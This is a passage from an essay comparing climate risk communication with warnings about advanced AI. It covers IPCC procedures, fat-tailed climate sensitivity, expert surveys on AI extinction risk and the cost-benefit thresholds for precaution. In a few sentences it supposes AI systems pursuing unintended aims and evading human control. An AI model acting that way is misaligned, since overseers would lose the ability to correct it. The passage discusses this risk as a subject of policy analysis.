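# What AI governance can learn from the failures of climate risk communication

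## What is climate risk communication, and why compare it with AI?

Climate risk communication is the work of telling the people who must decide how to respond to climate change, from householders to heads of government, how likely its harms are, how large they could be and how much remains uncertain. Scientists, campaigners and international bodies do most of this work. Their task is difficult because carbon dioxide has no colour or smell and the warming it causes builds too slowly for anyone to notice. The early damage also appeared mostly in regions far from the main audiences, as Moser and Dilling (2011) point out in *Communicating Climate Change*. Without experts, most people would not have known for decades that there was a problem.

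Like climate communicators, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence ask the public to act on a danger that has partly arrived and partly may never arrive, and they disagree about its size. Climate communicators have been doing this since the 1980s, long enough to see the results of their efforts.

### A short history, 1988 to 2026

Histories of climate risk communication usually start on 23 June 1988, when James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified to the US Senate's energy committee. Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, concluded that the earth was warmer than at any time in about a century of measurements, that scientists could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence, and that the effect was already large enough to change the odds of heat waves. In his model, the share of Washington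 summers that counted as hot would rise from one in three between 1950 and 1980 to 55 to 70 percent by the 1990s.

Hansen argued in two steps that greenhouse gases were causing the warming. First, he noted that the world had warmed by about 0.4°C against the 1950–1980 average and put the probability of a chance warming that large at about 1 percent, which gave him 99 percent confidence that the trend was real. He then compared the trend with his climate model's simulation of the effects of the extra gases. The size of the warming matched, and the pattern broadly matched too, with the upper atmosphere cooling while the ground warmed.

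In the same year, two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess climate research for governments. The panel published its first report in 1990. According to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023), the UN General Assembly took note of the findings and decided to open negotiations on a climate treaty. Governments signed that treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992.

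The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical targets for cutting emissions, but only for developed countries. At Copenhagen in 2009, governments tried to agree on a binding successor but produced only a short political accord. In Paris in 2015, nearly every country agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, and each wrote its own pledge. The governments also invited the IPCC to study the 1.5°C goal, and the panel delivered its report in October 2018.

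By 2026 the world had almost reached the lower figure, 1.5°C. From January to September the average surface temperature was about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 level, according to the WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). Pan (2026) reported in Yicai that the EU's Copernicus climate service put the chance of the full year exceeding 1.5°C above 99 percent, which would make 2026 the second such year, after 2024. A single year above 1.5°C does not breach the Paris limit, which applies to the long-term average. But UNEP now calls passing the limit "imminent and unavoidable" (quoted in Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, 2026), and even on its most favourable path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century before it falls.

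The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 percent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Rising emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use are expected to more than offset that fall, taking the total from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. That would be more than in any earlier year, as Katz-Rosene (2026) notes in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*. Growth has slowed, however, with total emissions rising by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 percent a year in the decade before.

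### How governments approve the science

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts and the possible responses. Under its own rules, its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing any (IPCC, 2021). Experts review the drafts first, then experts and governments together, then governments alone.

Governments then endorse the result through one of three procedures, depending on the document, and these differ in how closely governments read it (IPCC, 2024). They "accept" a working group's full report, agreeing that it gives a comprehensive and balanced view, without debating its sentences. They go section by section to "adopt" the synthesis report, which combines the working groups' findings. Only the Summary for Policymakers goes through "approval", in which delegates discuss every line until they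 agree on it. Ministers and journalists mostly read this summary, which runs to about 30 pages, while the full report runs to more than 1,000.

*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes what this looks like. Staff project the text on a screen at the front of the hall and highlight the passage under discussion in yellow. Delegates raise their country's flag to speak. The scientists who drafted the passage sit on the podium, explain the evidence, and judge whether a proposed change still fits the underlying report. When a dispute drags on, the chairs send it to a smaller group, which sometimes meets in a corridor. The first three or four sentences can take a morning or longer, because delegations don't need technical knowledge to have a view on an introduction. Most sessions end with a sleepless night. According to IISD, a research institute that covers the meetings, the session that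 approved the 2023 synthesis finished 49 hours late.

Governments pressed their national interests from the start. According to Hughes, the American delegation in 1990 wanted the summary to stress uncertainty, while the Soviet delegation asked for caveats and a mention of possible benefits to farming. The meeting ended at four in the morning with delegates shouting at one another on the podium. Some governments also have more influence than others. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the sessions Hughes examined, 104 sent an average of one delegate, who could not follow two side meetings at once. In the latest round of working-group approvals, India, Saudi Arabia, the United States, and the EU and its members made 59 percent of the recorded interventions.

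The IPCC says that having governments approve its summary line by line makes the text as direct and unambiguous as possible. Hughes finds that the process sometimes makes sentences vaguer or removes them. Both can be true, because the authors can refuse a change that contradicts their report, but that power protects the summary against false statements much better than against omissions. In return, the panel gains an advantage few scientific bodies have, because governments that have agreed to every line find it awkward to disown the summary later.

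Member countries can also veto the IPCC's decisions. In December 2026, after a run of failed meetings, they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off until March their dispute over when the next reports should appear. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading" and said that work can continue, but under very difficult conditions.

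### Four ways a warning can fail

A warning can fail in four ways. It can fail at accuracy, because the claim is wrong; at public understanding, because people take away something other than what the experts meant; at salience, because the issue carries little weight when people vote or act; or at policy, because governments do too little or nothing. The climate record shows that success at any of the first three does not ensure success at the next.

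Hansen's central claim has held up well. *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), a retrospective on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, judged him correct that greenhouse warming could already be distinguished from natural variability. His model predicted somewhat too much warming. It assumed that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 4.2°C (a figure called the climate sensitivity), and a value nearer 3.6°C would probably have matched the later trend better.

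Some press accounts differed from what Hansen had said. The United States was in the middle of a severe drought, and Hansen told the senators that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect". The Associated Press put that caveat in the first sentence of its report. Yet twenty years later Craig (2008), in Columbia University's magazine, reported that Hansen had told the committee that pollution was already "causing droughts and heat waves". The 99 percent figure was also misreported. Hansen's prepared statement applied it to the claim that the warming was no accident, and discussed the cause afterwards, but the Associated Press and Craig both applied it to the cause. These examples don't show what readers believed, but they do show that careful wording gives little protection against misreporting.

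Better science did not keep climate change in people's minds. The IPCC published a major assessment in 2007, and more findings of accelerating impacts followed. Yet Moser and Dilling report that opinion surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia dipped to new lows at the end of 2009, during a deep recession and after a year that had been cooler in many places. The public had also grown less sure that the warming was real, so understanding fell along with salience. The studies that Moser and Dilling review give clearer evidence that people who know more about climate change are not necessarily more concerned about it.

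Public attention does not reliably produce law. In the summer of 1988, James Hansen's testimony made headlines around the world. Within weeks, Craig writes, several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, and George H. W. Bush was promising to mobilize other countries. No national cap on American emissions resulted. The Columbia Climate School's *James Hansen's Climate Warning, 30 Years Later* (2018) reported that scientists overwhelmingly agreed Hansen had been right, and that most would say far too little had been done.

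The Paris Agreement was the greatest diplomatic success in this history, but the pledges that followed are not enough to meet its goal. According to UNEP figures reported by Carbon Brief, the world would have to cut emissions by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035 to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible. Current pledges, if every country kept them in full, would cut emissions by 5–8 percent by 2030 and 11–15 percent by 2035. These pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The policies in place point to 2.8°C, as the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reported.

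Emissions are a poor measure of how well climate communication works, because events unrelated to communication, such as oil shocks, also affect them. The Global Carbon Project attributes this year's small fall in fossil emissions to solar and wind power and to an oil shock from the conflict in Iran.

The steps can also happen out of order. The General Assembly opened treaty talks in 1990 on the basis of an expert report that most voters did not need to understand. Diplomats took up the 1.5°C goal before most scientists did. Hughes notes that it was not a significant research topic before Paris. So communicators who want a policy do not always have to persuade the public first, and even after they do, most of the work may remain.

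### The information deficit assumption

Many climate communicators have nonetheless assumed that people fail to act because they lack information, and that people who know the facts will support action. Researchers call this the information deficit model. Moser and Dilling define it as the view that information and understanding are both necessary and sufficient for people to change their behaviour or engage in politics. Their leading example is *An Inconvenient Truth*, the film in which the former US vice president Al Gore explains climate science to a lecture audience.

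They call the model a "deep-seated, if flawed belief", and the research they review supports that judgment. Knowledge of what causes climate change correlates only moderately with appropriate behaviour. Learning about the problem can even discourage action, because people may feel they have already done something or may become overwhelmed. Values, incentives, social support and practical help do more to change behaviour. A family that wants to insulate its house may pay for an energy audit, then stall because nobody helps it choose a contractor or finance the work, and more information about climate change would not solve that problem.

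The argument that communication is not enough is strong, but the argument that it is unnecessary is much weaker, and Moser and Dilling do not really make it. They call communication essential because people cannot see the problem for themselves. Much of their evidence also concerns household behaviour, such as insulating a house, which is very different from voting for a carbon tax. Researchers have since run many experiments on whether facts change political support, for whom and for how long.

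### What people warn of in AI

Warnings about AI come from several groups that are sometimes critical of one another. Some researchers focus on near-term harms, those already occurring or expected within a few years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Others warn of fraud, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Trade unions worry about job loss, as do some of the people who sell AI. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. The most severe warnings concern loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended and that people can no longer correct. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or a comparably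 permanent catastrophe, through loss of control or in some other way. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The public decisions at stake are as varied as the warnings. Legislators have to decide whether frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, must test those models before release and let outsiders check the results. They also have to decide who pays when a system does harm, what happens to workers whose jobs disappear, and whether to pause or ban some kinds of development. A single country can make some of these decisions alone, but a pause would probably require several countries to agree, which climate negotiators have struggled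 to achieve since 1990. People also care about different decisions. A voter worried about losing her job may not care about the risk of human extinction, and a researcher who does may regard a law on hiring software as a distraction.

Climate communicators faced four difficulties that matter most for these decisions. They had to choose how to discuss worst cases that were unlikely but very severe. Opponents accused them of alarmism, or exaggerating the danger. They had to ask people with present troubles to make sacrifices to reduce future harm. And companies with money at stake paid to make the evidence look weaker than it was. AI differs from climate change in ways that may weaken the comparison on any of the four. For example, some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that build it.

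## How should experts talk about unlikely catastrophes?

When a minister asks a climate scientist how bad warming could get, an honest answer is that the most probable outcome is serious and a much worse one is improbable but hard to rule out. Risk analysts call the worse outcome a tail risk, because it lies at the far end of the range of possibilities. The scientist may mislead the minister about the danger by leaving it out, or lose her trust by dwelling on it. Climate scientists have at least been able to argue about tail risks with equations and measurements, which people who warn of an AI catastrophe mostly lack.

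### Why very high warming is hard to rule out

*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) uses simple arithmetic to explain why climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has such a long upper tail. If nothing else changed, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too, and they contribute the most uncertainty. These feedbacks add warming in proportion to the warming that has already happened, and the extra warming produces more feedback.

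Let f be the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks. The final warming is then 1.2°C plus f times itself, which rearranges to:

warming = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

The planet warms by 2.4°C if f is 0.5, by 3.4°C if f is 0.65, and by 6.0°C if f is 0.8. Both increases in f are 0.15, but the first adds 1.0°C of warming and the second adds 2.6°C.

Climate models typically gave an average f of about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the true value is one standard deviation lower, the warming is 2.5°C, about a degree less than expected, but if it is one standard deviation higher, the warming is 5.5°C, about two degrees more. So even if scientists are as likely to have overestimated f as to have underestimated it, an underestimate would put their warming forecast further off than an overestimate of the same size.

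Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress in climate science would not narrow the range much. Hannart and colleagues (2009) objected that even in this simple framework, a smaller spread in feedbacks reduces the uncertainty about sensitivity almost in proportion. The formula partly supports both views. If the average f stays at 0.65 and its standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C stays at about 18 percent, as Roe and Baker would expect. But the chance that f is high enough for more than 8°C falls from 16 percent to 2 percent. So research can make the most extreme cases much less probable while hardly changing the odds of the very bad ones just below them.

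Research eventually narrowed the range. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2021 gives a best estimate of 3°C and a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C, compared with 1.5 to 4.5°C in the previous assessment. Its "very likely" range is 2 to 5°C, though the panel has only medium confidence in the upper end.

### The dismal theorem

Harvard economist Martin Weitzman worked out how a long tail affects cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a policy with the harm it is expected to prevent. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he distinguished thin tails from fat ones. Under a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, extreme outcomes become rare so quickly that an economist can ignore everything beyond some point and still get nearly the right answer. Under a fat-tailed distribution, they become rare only slowly, and there may be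 no point beyond which the economist can safely ignore them.

Weitzman argued that not knowing how widely outcomes could vary should itself make us assign more probability to extreme ones. Scientists have only a limited number of observations from which to estimate the spread, and none of human society on a planet ten degrees warmer. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, some of the curves that fit the evidence are very wide, and averaging over all of them gives a distribution with fat tails.

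Each further loss also does more harm as people become poorer. In a standard economic model with a common value for aversion to risk, an extra loaf of bread is worth four times as much to a society with half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one with a hundredth of it. As the economist adds up worse and worse cases, the value of the loaf grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the total grows without limit. Taken literally, the model implies that people today should give up an unlimited amount to guarantee one more loaf in the future.

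Weitzman avoided a literal infinity by putting a floor under consumption, which makes the answer finite. He tied the floor's height to how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. His "dismal theorem" states that, with any finite amount of evidence, the answer still grows without limit as the value of survival rises. The theorem requires that nobody can set a ceiling on the losses in advance, that the evidence leaves very wide distributions possible, and that people stay averse to risk even as consumption falls to starvation levels.

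Weitzman also estimated that, if governments tightened climate policy only gradually, there was a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He began with 22 published studies of climate sensitivity and took from them a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 7°C. He then used the same formula as Roe and Baker and added 0.067 to f, for the carbon that warming releases from thawing soils and other natural stores. This addition raises a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C, but raises one of 3.4°C, near the middle of the range, only to 4.2°C. Weitzman called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and his starting point now looks too high, since the IPCC considers it very likely that sensitivity, without the extra carbon, is below 5°C.

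William Nordhaus of Yale, a pioneer of climate economics, disagreed with Weitzman. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) illustrates the problem with an asteroid that has a minuscule chance of destroying the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Weitzman's model implies that the world should pay however small the chance, even 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus found this unrealistic, because societies do tolerate tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive.

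Nordhaus also thought that scientists could set an upper limit on climate sensitivity. He used 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice to derive a limit of about 12°C, which is uncomfortably high but avoids the theorem's infinite result. He also looked at economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950 and found that severe ones were common, but that the tail of their distribution was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. His other objection was that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing can prevent the worst outcome, its probability has no bearing on what to do. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", but he advised economists to keep looking and listed "robotic enslavement" among the other candidates.

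Weitzman had already replied to the 2009 version in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the mathematics. Even if temperature has a ceiling, nobody knows what 10°C would do to civilisation. Economists had estimated the damage from a few degrees of warming and extended the curve to higher temperatures. Almost any curve can fit the damage at low temperatures, but those curves differ enormously at high ones.

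Nordhaus had the stronger argument about infinity. But he also granted that rare events can change the best policy even when the total expected loss is finite, a weaker claim that matters more in practice. His example was building codes near an earthquake fault. If engineers plan for the worst earthquake in a century, they might keep buildings 100 metres away. If they plan for the worst in a thousand years, and then in ten thousand, the safe distance may grow and then level off. A best policy exists, but engineers who considered only the first century would have missed it. Economists who leave out the unlikely extremes of climate change could make the same mistake, whether or not the dismal theorem holds.

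### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists who write assessments have to decide how much to say about unlikely, extreme outcomes. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that these scientists tend to say too little. Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for an undramatic one. The paper calls this "erring on the side of least drama".

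The evidence comes from comparing forecasts with outcomes. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than any model in the 2007 assessment had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections up to then included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the air.

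Two counterexamples are the IPCC's first report, in 1990, which predicted more warming and sea-level rise than followed, and James Hansen's 1988 model, which also predicted somewhat too much warming. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had few comparisons to draw on, and several of those used the same data. The pattern of underestimates is fairly convincing for the years they cover, but the explanation is less certain, because a forecast can also be too low when scientists have no model of a process that later matters.

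The IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise is hard to classify for this reason. Its summary gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, and the table heading stated that this excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The IPCC (2007) explained that models of some key processes did not yet exist. It included the recent acceleration of the ice sheets but assumed that it would continue unchanged, which added only about 3.5 centimetres over 110 years. It also calculated the effect of growing ice discharge but left the result out of the range. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes the accompanying caveat that "larger values cannot be excluded".

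The IPCC hid nothing, and it had a sound reason for the omission. But an engineer who needs a height for a sea wall will look for the largest number in the table, and the IPCC had calculated that number without the process most likely to make it wrong. Within weeks, RealClimate (2007) corrected mistaken versions of the projection and warned readers that 59 centimetres was "not the full story".

By 2021 the IPCC had found a better way to present the same ignorance. In its summary, it gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It also says that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, "cannot be ruled out", because scientists do not understand the ice sheets well enough. The graph shows this possibility as a dashed line outside the shaded ranges. The IPCC calls this a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline, meaning a physically possible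 course of events whose probability is low or not well known. The engineer now has a number for the worst case and a warning that confidence in it is low.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider called the wider dilemma a "double ethical bind". Scientists owe the public every caveat, but they also want to reduce a danger, and journalists rarely have room for the caveats. Schneider hoped that scientists could be both honest and effective, and the dashed line is a modest example of how they can.

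### What readers make of "very likely"

The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for probability, which gives its hundreds of authors a common standard. In its 2021 summary, "very likely" means a probability of 90 to 100 percent, "likely" 66 to 100 percent, "unlikely" 0 to 33 percent and "very unlikely" 0 to 10 percent. Readers can easily miss that a "likely" range may leave a one-in-three chance that the truth lies outside it, so even the 1.01 metres at the top of the 2021 sea-level range is far below the worst case.

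In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues published an experiment testing whether readers understand these words. They gave people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 assessment and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Readers typically put "very likely" well below 90 percent, even when they could consult the IPCC's definitions. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages, the same team again found that people underestimated how sure scientists were of probable outcomes and overestimated the chances of improbable ones.

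Budescu's team also tested printing the numerical range next to the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90 percent)", and found that readers came closer to the intended meaning. This adds a few characters per sentence, but it only helps when experts have a number to print, and they often don't have one for the collapse of an ice sheet.

### How much attention do the worst cases deserve?

Researchers can also neglect the tail by not studying it. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Florian Jehn and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mentioned different levels of warming and compared the counts with each level's probability. They reported that warming of 3°C or more received less attention than its probability justified. A follow-up in 2022 found that the reports' focus had shifted towards lower temperatures over time, probably partly because governments asked for research on 1.5°C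 after the Paris Agreement. Counting mentions is also a crude measure, since one good chapter on 4°C could be more informative than a hundred passing references.

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called for a research programme on how climate change could lead to the collapse of societies or even human extinction. They wanted to know how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease might combine, and they proposed a special IPCC report on catastrophic outcomes. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated, and that climate research already relied too heavily on implausibly high emissions.

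The two sides were partly counting different things. A government could read thousands of studies that use a very high emissions scenario and still learn little about whether its food supply would survive 4°C. The critics' complaint about emissions has since gained support, because modellers have dropped the old highest pathways from their new set as implausible, according to IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time in four generations* (2026). But dropping those pathways does not rule out very high climate sensitivity, which would make any given amount of emissions more dangerous.

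A comparison of climate models published in March 2026 by Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues supports Kemp's side on this point. *Limiting global warming to 2C would not 'rule out' extreme impacts* (Tandon, 2026) reported that the worst projections for a world 2°C warmer were often more severe than the average projections at 3 or 4°C. For drought in the main crop-growing regions, 10 of the 42 models at 2°C exceeded the average for 4°C (Nature Asia, 2026). An outside scientist cautioned in Live Science's *Extreme wildfires, droughts and storms could happen even under moderate global warming* (2026) that this compares extremes at one temperature with averages at another. He is right, and the results don't show that 2°C is as bad as 4°C. But a government that plans only for the average at 2°C could be unprepared for more severe effects.

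Some scientists now write worst-case scenarios for planners. The National Centre for Atmospheric Science's *Climate scientists explain* describes a set of high-impact, low-likelihood scenarios for the United Kingdom, which officials can use to test their plans. A water company can test its plans against a severe drought without knowing the drought's exact probability. It needs to know that the drought is physically possible and how it would affect the reservoirs.

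### Expert probabilities of an AI catastrophe

The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk from May 2023 gave no probability. This probably helped it collect signatures, because a scientist who put the risk at 1 percent and another who put it at 50 percent could both sign. But readers had to guess how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

Surveys give some idea of how likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) recounts a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Asked about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance to an "extremely good" outcome and a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues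 surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparably bad.

The median answer was 5 percent, but researchers disagreed widely. Many gave answers close to zero, and a sizeable minority gave very high ones. Being an expert in building AI also doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting what it will do to society.

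In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists in particular risks spend months debating with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events a year or so ahead. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 12 and 2 percent. The debate hardly narrowed the gap, even with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

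The superforecasters' track record is a reason to trust them over the specialists, who may also have chosen their field because they were already worried. But when the institute checked the tournament's short-range questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, against 8.6 percent from the specialists, and AI systems reached it that July. This weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI. But it does little to support the specialists' 3 percent estimate, because someone can be right about how capable AI will become and wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

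The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. A large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio writes it, with backing from some 30 governments. Unlike the IPCC's summary, it does not need governments to approve every line. The first edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts found losing control of AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The second edition, in February 2026, also described disagreement and did not offer an agreed probability.

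That describes the field honestly, and an average would have hidden how deep the split is. But it gives a legislator little to act on, because "experts disagree" could mean 1 percent against 3 percent or 1 percent against 90 percent, and the two cases may call for different laws.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks policymakers can act sensibly without settling the disagreement. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and dismissed the worry as fearmongering. Price objected that the editors could not have known enough to dismiss it, though he did not claim that catastrophe was likely.

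Price supported this by comparing the harm done by different errors. Hospitals admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one heart attack patient is much worse than admitting several people with indigestion. Courts instead risk acquitting guilty people, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. If AI could kill everyone, wrongly ignoring the danger is far worse than wrongly investigating it, so those who want to dismiss the danger bear more of the burden of proof. Price suggested commercial aviation as a rough standard. Airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he regarded that as the highest rate people should accept from a technology that threatens the species.

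A break-even calculation shows how likely a catastrophe must be to justify the cost of preventing it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 percent of the world's output and would fully prevent a catastrophe that destroys 50 percent of it. The precaution pays for itself if the catastrophe's probability is above 2 percent, because 2 percent of 50 is 1. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4 percent. If it always works but people dislike large losses as strongly as in Weitzman's model, the threshold is about 1 percent.

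The same calculation shows when the experts' disagreement matters. Extinction would destroy all output, so a fully effective precaution that costs 1 percent breaks even at a probability of 1 percent. The specialists' 3 percent would justify it and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would not. A precaution that costs a tenth as much breaks even at 0.1 percent, and both groups should favour it. Legislators could therefore adopt cheap measures, which might include testing and outside inspection, without deciding who is right. They can't avoid the question if the proposal is a long pause in development, because that could be very expensive. (These sums leave out the value of future generations, which would lower every threshold, and any benefits of AI that a precaution delays, which would raise them.)

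Price considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block any technology by imagining a large enough disaster. This is a version of the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You don't believe him, but if the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make handing it over worthwhile. Nordhaus's asteroid example raises the same problem for Weitzman.

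Price replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny", and that decision-makers should listen to such warnings only when they come from people with relevant expertise. This is a good answer to the Pascal's mugging objection, because a risk that many specialists put at several percent is very different from a stranger's promise. However, it makes the argument depend on whether the experts' numbers are meaningful.

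### What does a probability mean without a physical model?

Critch and Krueger estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural causes in the next century is at most about 1 percent, and they give a clear basis for it. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. A rule from the mathematician Laplace adds one to the number of past disasters (zero) and two to the number of trials (100), then divides the first by the second to get 1 in 102. The estimate is crude, but anyone can check the reasoning. The method doesn't work for AI, because people have never lived with machines more capable than themselves, so there are no past centuries to count.

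Climate scientists have more evidence for their estimates of extreme warming than AI researchers have for their estimates of extinction. They know from physics that doubling carbon dioxide would by itself cause 1.2°C of warming, they can estimate the feedbacks separately, and they can compare the result with past ice ages and warm periods. The probability of extreme warming still depends partly on judgment, as Weitzman stressed. AI researchers have no equation like Roe and Baker's, so one who gives extinction a 5 percent chance is reporting a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which she would bet if the bet could be paid out.

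Price argues that this is a difference of degree. Decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, for example, engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The managers would have done better to take the engineers' rough estimate seriously.

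But the *Challenger* engineers were judging a part they had designed, and they had data on how it behaved in the cold. AI researchers are judging systems that don't exist yet, in a society that will have changed by the time they do. A figure such as 5 percent is therefore too rough to give much support to a policy that is worthwhile at 5 percent but not at 3. It can still support coarser distinctions. An expert who says 5 percent is denying that the risk is one in a million, and can be asked to explain why it is so much higher.

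Experts can make such numbers more useful by estimating each step towards a catastrophe separately. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 depends on whether developers build systems capable of causing one, whether those systems pursue aims that nobody intended, and whether people notice in time to stop them. Two researchers who say 1 and 20 percent may disagree about only one step, and separate estimates would show which one. They would also show disagreements that a shared total hides, since two researchers who both say 5 percent may disagree about every step. Some of the steps also produce evidence within a few years. Forecasters can bet on what AI systems will be able to do next year, and evaluators can test whether existing systems evade human control. People can then check whether a forecaster was right about the steps that would lead to human extinction, even though nobody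 could ever score a forecast of extinction that came true.

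## Did charges of alarmism do lasting damage?

Opponents of climate policy have accused scientists of alarmism since the 1990s. Many supporters of climate policy worry that one exaggerated warning will make people ignore the next. They are right to worry only if scientists exaggerated, or seemed to, and the public trusted them less afterwards.

### How the temperature projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough test of the projections. It compares 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observed warming within statistical uncertainty, four were too warm and three were too cool.

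A projection can miss for two reasons. The model may get the physics wrong, or the modellers may guess wrongly how much greenhouse gas people will emit. To separate the two, Hausfather and his colleagues looked at how much warming each model produced for a given "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other pollutants trap:

warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

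The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is lower than the climate sensitivity because the oceans take centuries to warm fully. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

Critics often cite James Hansen's 1988 projection. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, had about 54 percent more warming than occurred. But forcing in that scenario grew 27 percent faster than in reality, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so his model produced about 21 percent too much warming for a given forcing, which is within the uncertainty.

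The test has limits. A projection that covers only a few years can match observations because its uncertainty is so wide, and one of the four authors directs the institute that Hansen used to run. The test also covers only global average temperature, and the IPCC's early projections of sea level rise and Arctic ice loss were too low. But Hausfather and his colleagues found no systematic tendency to predict too much or too little warming, which is strong evidence against the charge that climate models exaggerate, and critics have better examples of alarmism than the models.

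### The glaciers that would be gone by 2035

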